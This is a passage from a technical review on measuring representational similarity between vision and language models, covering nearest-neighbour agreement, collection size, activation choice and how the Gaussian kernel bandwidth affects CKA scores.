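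Another study, by You and colleagues (2026), reports global agreement using minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs through links with the smallest possible total length. Shi and colleagues point out that such a tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. About 88 per cent of the links that the vision and language models shared were of this kind, so the trees provide little evidence beyond what nearest neighbours already show.

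### The choice of inputs

Corrections for sampling help researchers estimate how similar two systems are on one distribution of inputs, but the similarity may still differ on another distribution. In the macaque recordings, Xiong and colleagues found that the size of CKD differed between pictures of animals and pictures of food.

The number of inputs also changes what a neighbour measure tests. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the few other vehicles. Among millions, a vision model may find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make. Agreement fell sharply as Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours in larger collections.

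| Collection | Same nearest neighbour | Shared among nearest 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Agreement between two image models, or between two text models, persisted in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models was also stable when the number of neighbours was set at 1 per cent of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They add that comparing ten neighbours out of 1,024 already tests only broad categories, so the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration may be fairly coarse.

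Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in agreement to scale, since an item's tenth-nearest neighbour is much closer in a larger collection. The two accounts are compatible, because models can agree about which pictures show vehicles and disagree about which cars are most alike. Full convergence would require both kinds of agreement, and the results from larger collections are evidence against it for the models tested. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement rises with language ability but levels off in recent models.

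The score depends on which activations one records, even when the captions and pictures stay the same. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, averaging activations over generated text instead of the prompt more than doubled CKA, even though they had corrected for sampled inputs. Randomness in the generated text can't explain the increase, because regenerating the text with a different seed typically changed the score by only about 0.005.

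### The bandwidth of a nonlinear kernel

With a Gaussian kernel, the score also depends on the bandwidth. Alvarez proved that a very large bandwidth gives a score close to linear CKA. With a very small bandwidth, each response is similar only to itself, so the kernel matrix approaches the identity and any two layers score close to 1. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, found that with small bandwidths this happens quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

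This affects Gröger and colleagues' conclusion that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. They based it on Gaussian CKA with a bandwidth of 0.1, which fell to about zero after calibration. In Koepke and colleagues' data, a picture's nearest neighbour among the 1,024 had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 in the vision model. If the responses have length 1, as in Huh and colleagues' procedure, the kernel entry for that similarity is about two billionths. The kernel would then contain almost no information about distances, so the calibrated score would be near zero whether or not the models agreed on them. At a bandwidth of 0.5, Gröger and colleagues did find significant agreement, though it stopped increasing for the largest models.

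Small bandwidths can still be useful when the data have few dimensions. Islam and colleagues compared points on a spiral with points on an S-shaped curve, both of which unroll into the same simple shape. Gaussian CKA gave a low score at the usual bandwidth, the median distance between points, but a smaller bandwidth revealed the match.

One proposed kernel keeps only each input's nearest neighbours and adjusts the bandwidth separately for each input. In artificial examples, its scores depended much less on the number of neighbours than Gaussian CKA's scores did on the bandwidth. On the *ReSi* tests, it had the best typical rank for image models, but ordinary Gaussian CKA was clearly better for language models.
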